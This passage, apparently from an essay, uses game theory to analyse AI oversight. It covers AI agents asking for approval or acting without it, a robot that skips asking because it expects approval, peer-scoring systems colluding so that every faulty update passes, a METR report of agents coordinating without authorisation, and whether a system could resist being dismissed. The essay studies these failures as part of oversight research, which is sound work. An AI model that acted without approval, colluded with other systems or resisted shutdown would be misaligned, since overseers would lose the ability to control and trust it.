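| **AI asks** | −5.1 | −0.2 |

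The best result by far is for the AI to ask and the human to check. But the AI acting and the human trusting is also an equilibrium, because neither asking nor checking achieves anything without the other. Shared goals are therefore not enough, and the players must also learn to expect each other to ask and check.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, acting instead of asking never benefits the AI while harming the human. The two players' incentives must move together closely enough, and the human must not benefit simply from hearing the question. If their rewards are identical, the result follows immediately. If each player also has private rewards of up to *κ* per step, and both discount the future by a factor *γ* per step, the human can lose at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*). For *κ* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.99, that limit is 4, which is forty times the penalty for a question. The guarantee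 therefore weakens quickly on long tasks.

In experiments, the players found the good equilibrium. In a simulated grid where lava had appeared on a route the AI had already learned, unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. Both players still intervened at 28% of steps. In a second experiment, two language models with 30 billion parameters learned the roles on 114 office and household tasks whose instructions had risky gaps, such as a request to place a trade that did not say how much to buy. On 30 new tasks, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model playing the human checked at 99.8% and 2.7%. However, a busy person may not learn exactly when to expect a question, as a trained model can.

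Tong (2026) shows in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* that asking a human for approval can fail to prevent harm even when the human and the AI want the same thing. Suppose a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf. A safe grasp is worth 430 to the operator, and one that brings down the shelf is worth −840. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the grasp is dangerous, while the robot knows from its sensors whether it is. Her expected value from the grasp is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve it if the robot asked. Asking lowers the robot's payoff, so a robot that expects her approval goes ahead without asking, and the shelf comes down if the grasp is dangerous.

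The failure disappears if the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has seen danger, because she would then stop it every time it asked. In Tong's model, she can learn this over repeated rounds by seeing the results of earlier actions, though her mistakes in the first few rounds may do serious harm.

### Collusion and the last judge

In the factory example, the owner would pay up to 400 to avoid the fine, but the inspector earns only 50 for reporting him, so any bribe between 50 and 400 would leave both of them better off. Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that enforcers should earn enough to make corruption unattractive. If the inspector kept the whole fine, no bribe could benefit them both. But she would then have a strong reason to invent offences, and somebody would have to judge her reports.

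Peer scoring has a similar weakness. In the software update example, two honest systems earn 2/3 each on average, while two systems that always report a green light earn 7/9 each, and every faulty update is released. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium does not rule this out, because it covers only changes by one system at a time. Either system could raise its score to 1 by breaking the agreement and reporting a warning, which is the usual reason cartels collapse. Copies of one model might find it easier to keep to such an agreement if each expects the other to reason as it does. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents had coordinated without authorisation.

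Debate offers better protection against collusion because the writer and the critic divide a fixed number of votes, so any agreement that gives one more gives the other less. They have nothing to gain from colluding as long as votes are all they care about. The solver and the auditor do not divide a fixed total, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs may collude. Their remedy is to set both models' rewards together, but the experiment did not test it against models that were trying to cooperate.

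These methods also need something reliable at the end of the chain of overseers. Agarwal and colleagues had test suites that could show whether a program worked. Kenton and colleagues trained with an unreliable judge, but they needed an answer key to find out that debate had helped and that the critic needed a word limit. Overman and Bayati gave their players a penalty for unsafe actions, so somebody had already decided which actions were unsafe. Peer prediction comes closest to doing without a judge, but it relies on other participants whose answers are worth predicting.

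Hurwicz put voters at the top of his chain because they feel the effects of bad enforcement and can dismiss the people responsible. But someone who relies on an AI system's proof or medical advice may not notice an error until long after she has acted on it. Dismissing the system is also a legal strategy in Hurwicz's sense, and it works only if the system cannot resist in the true game.
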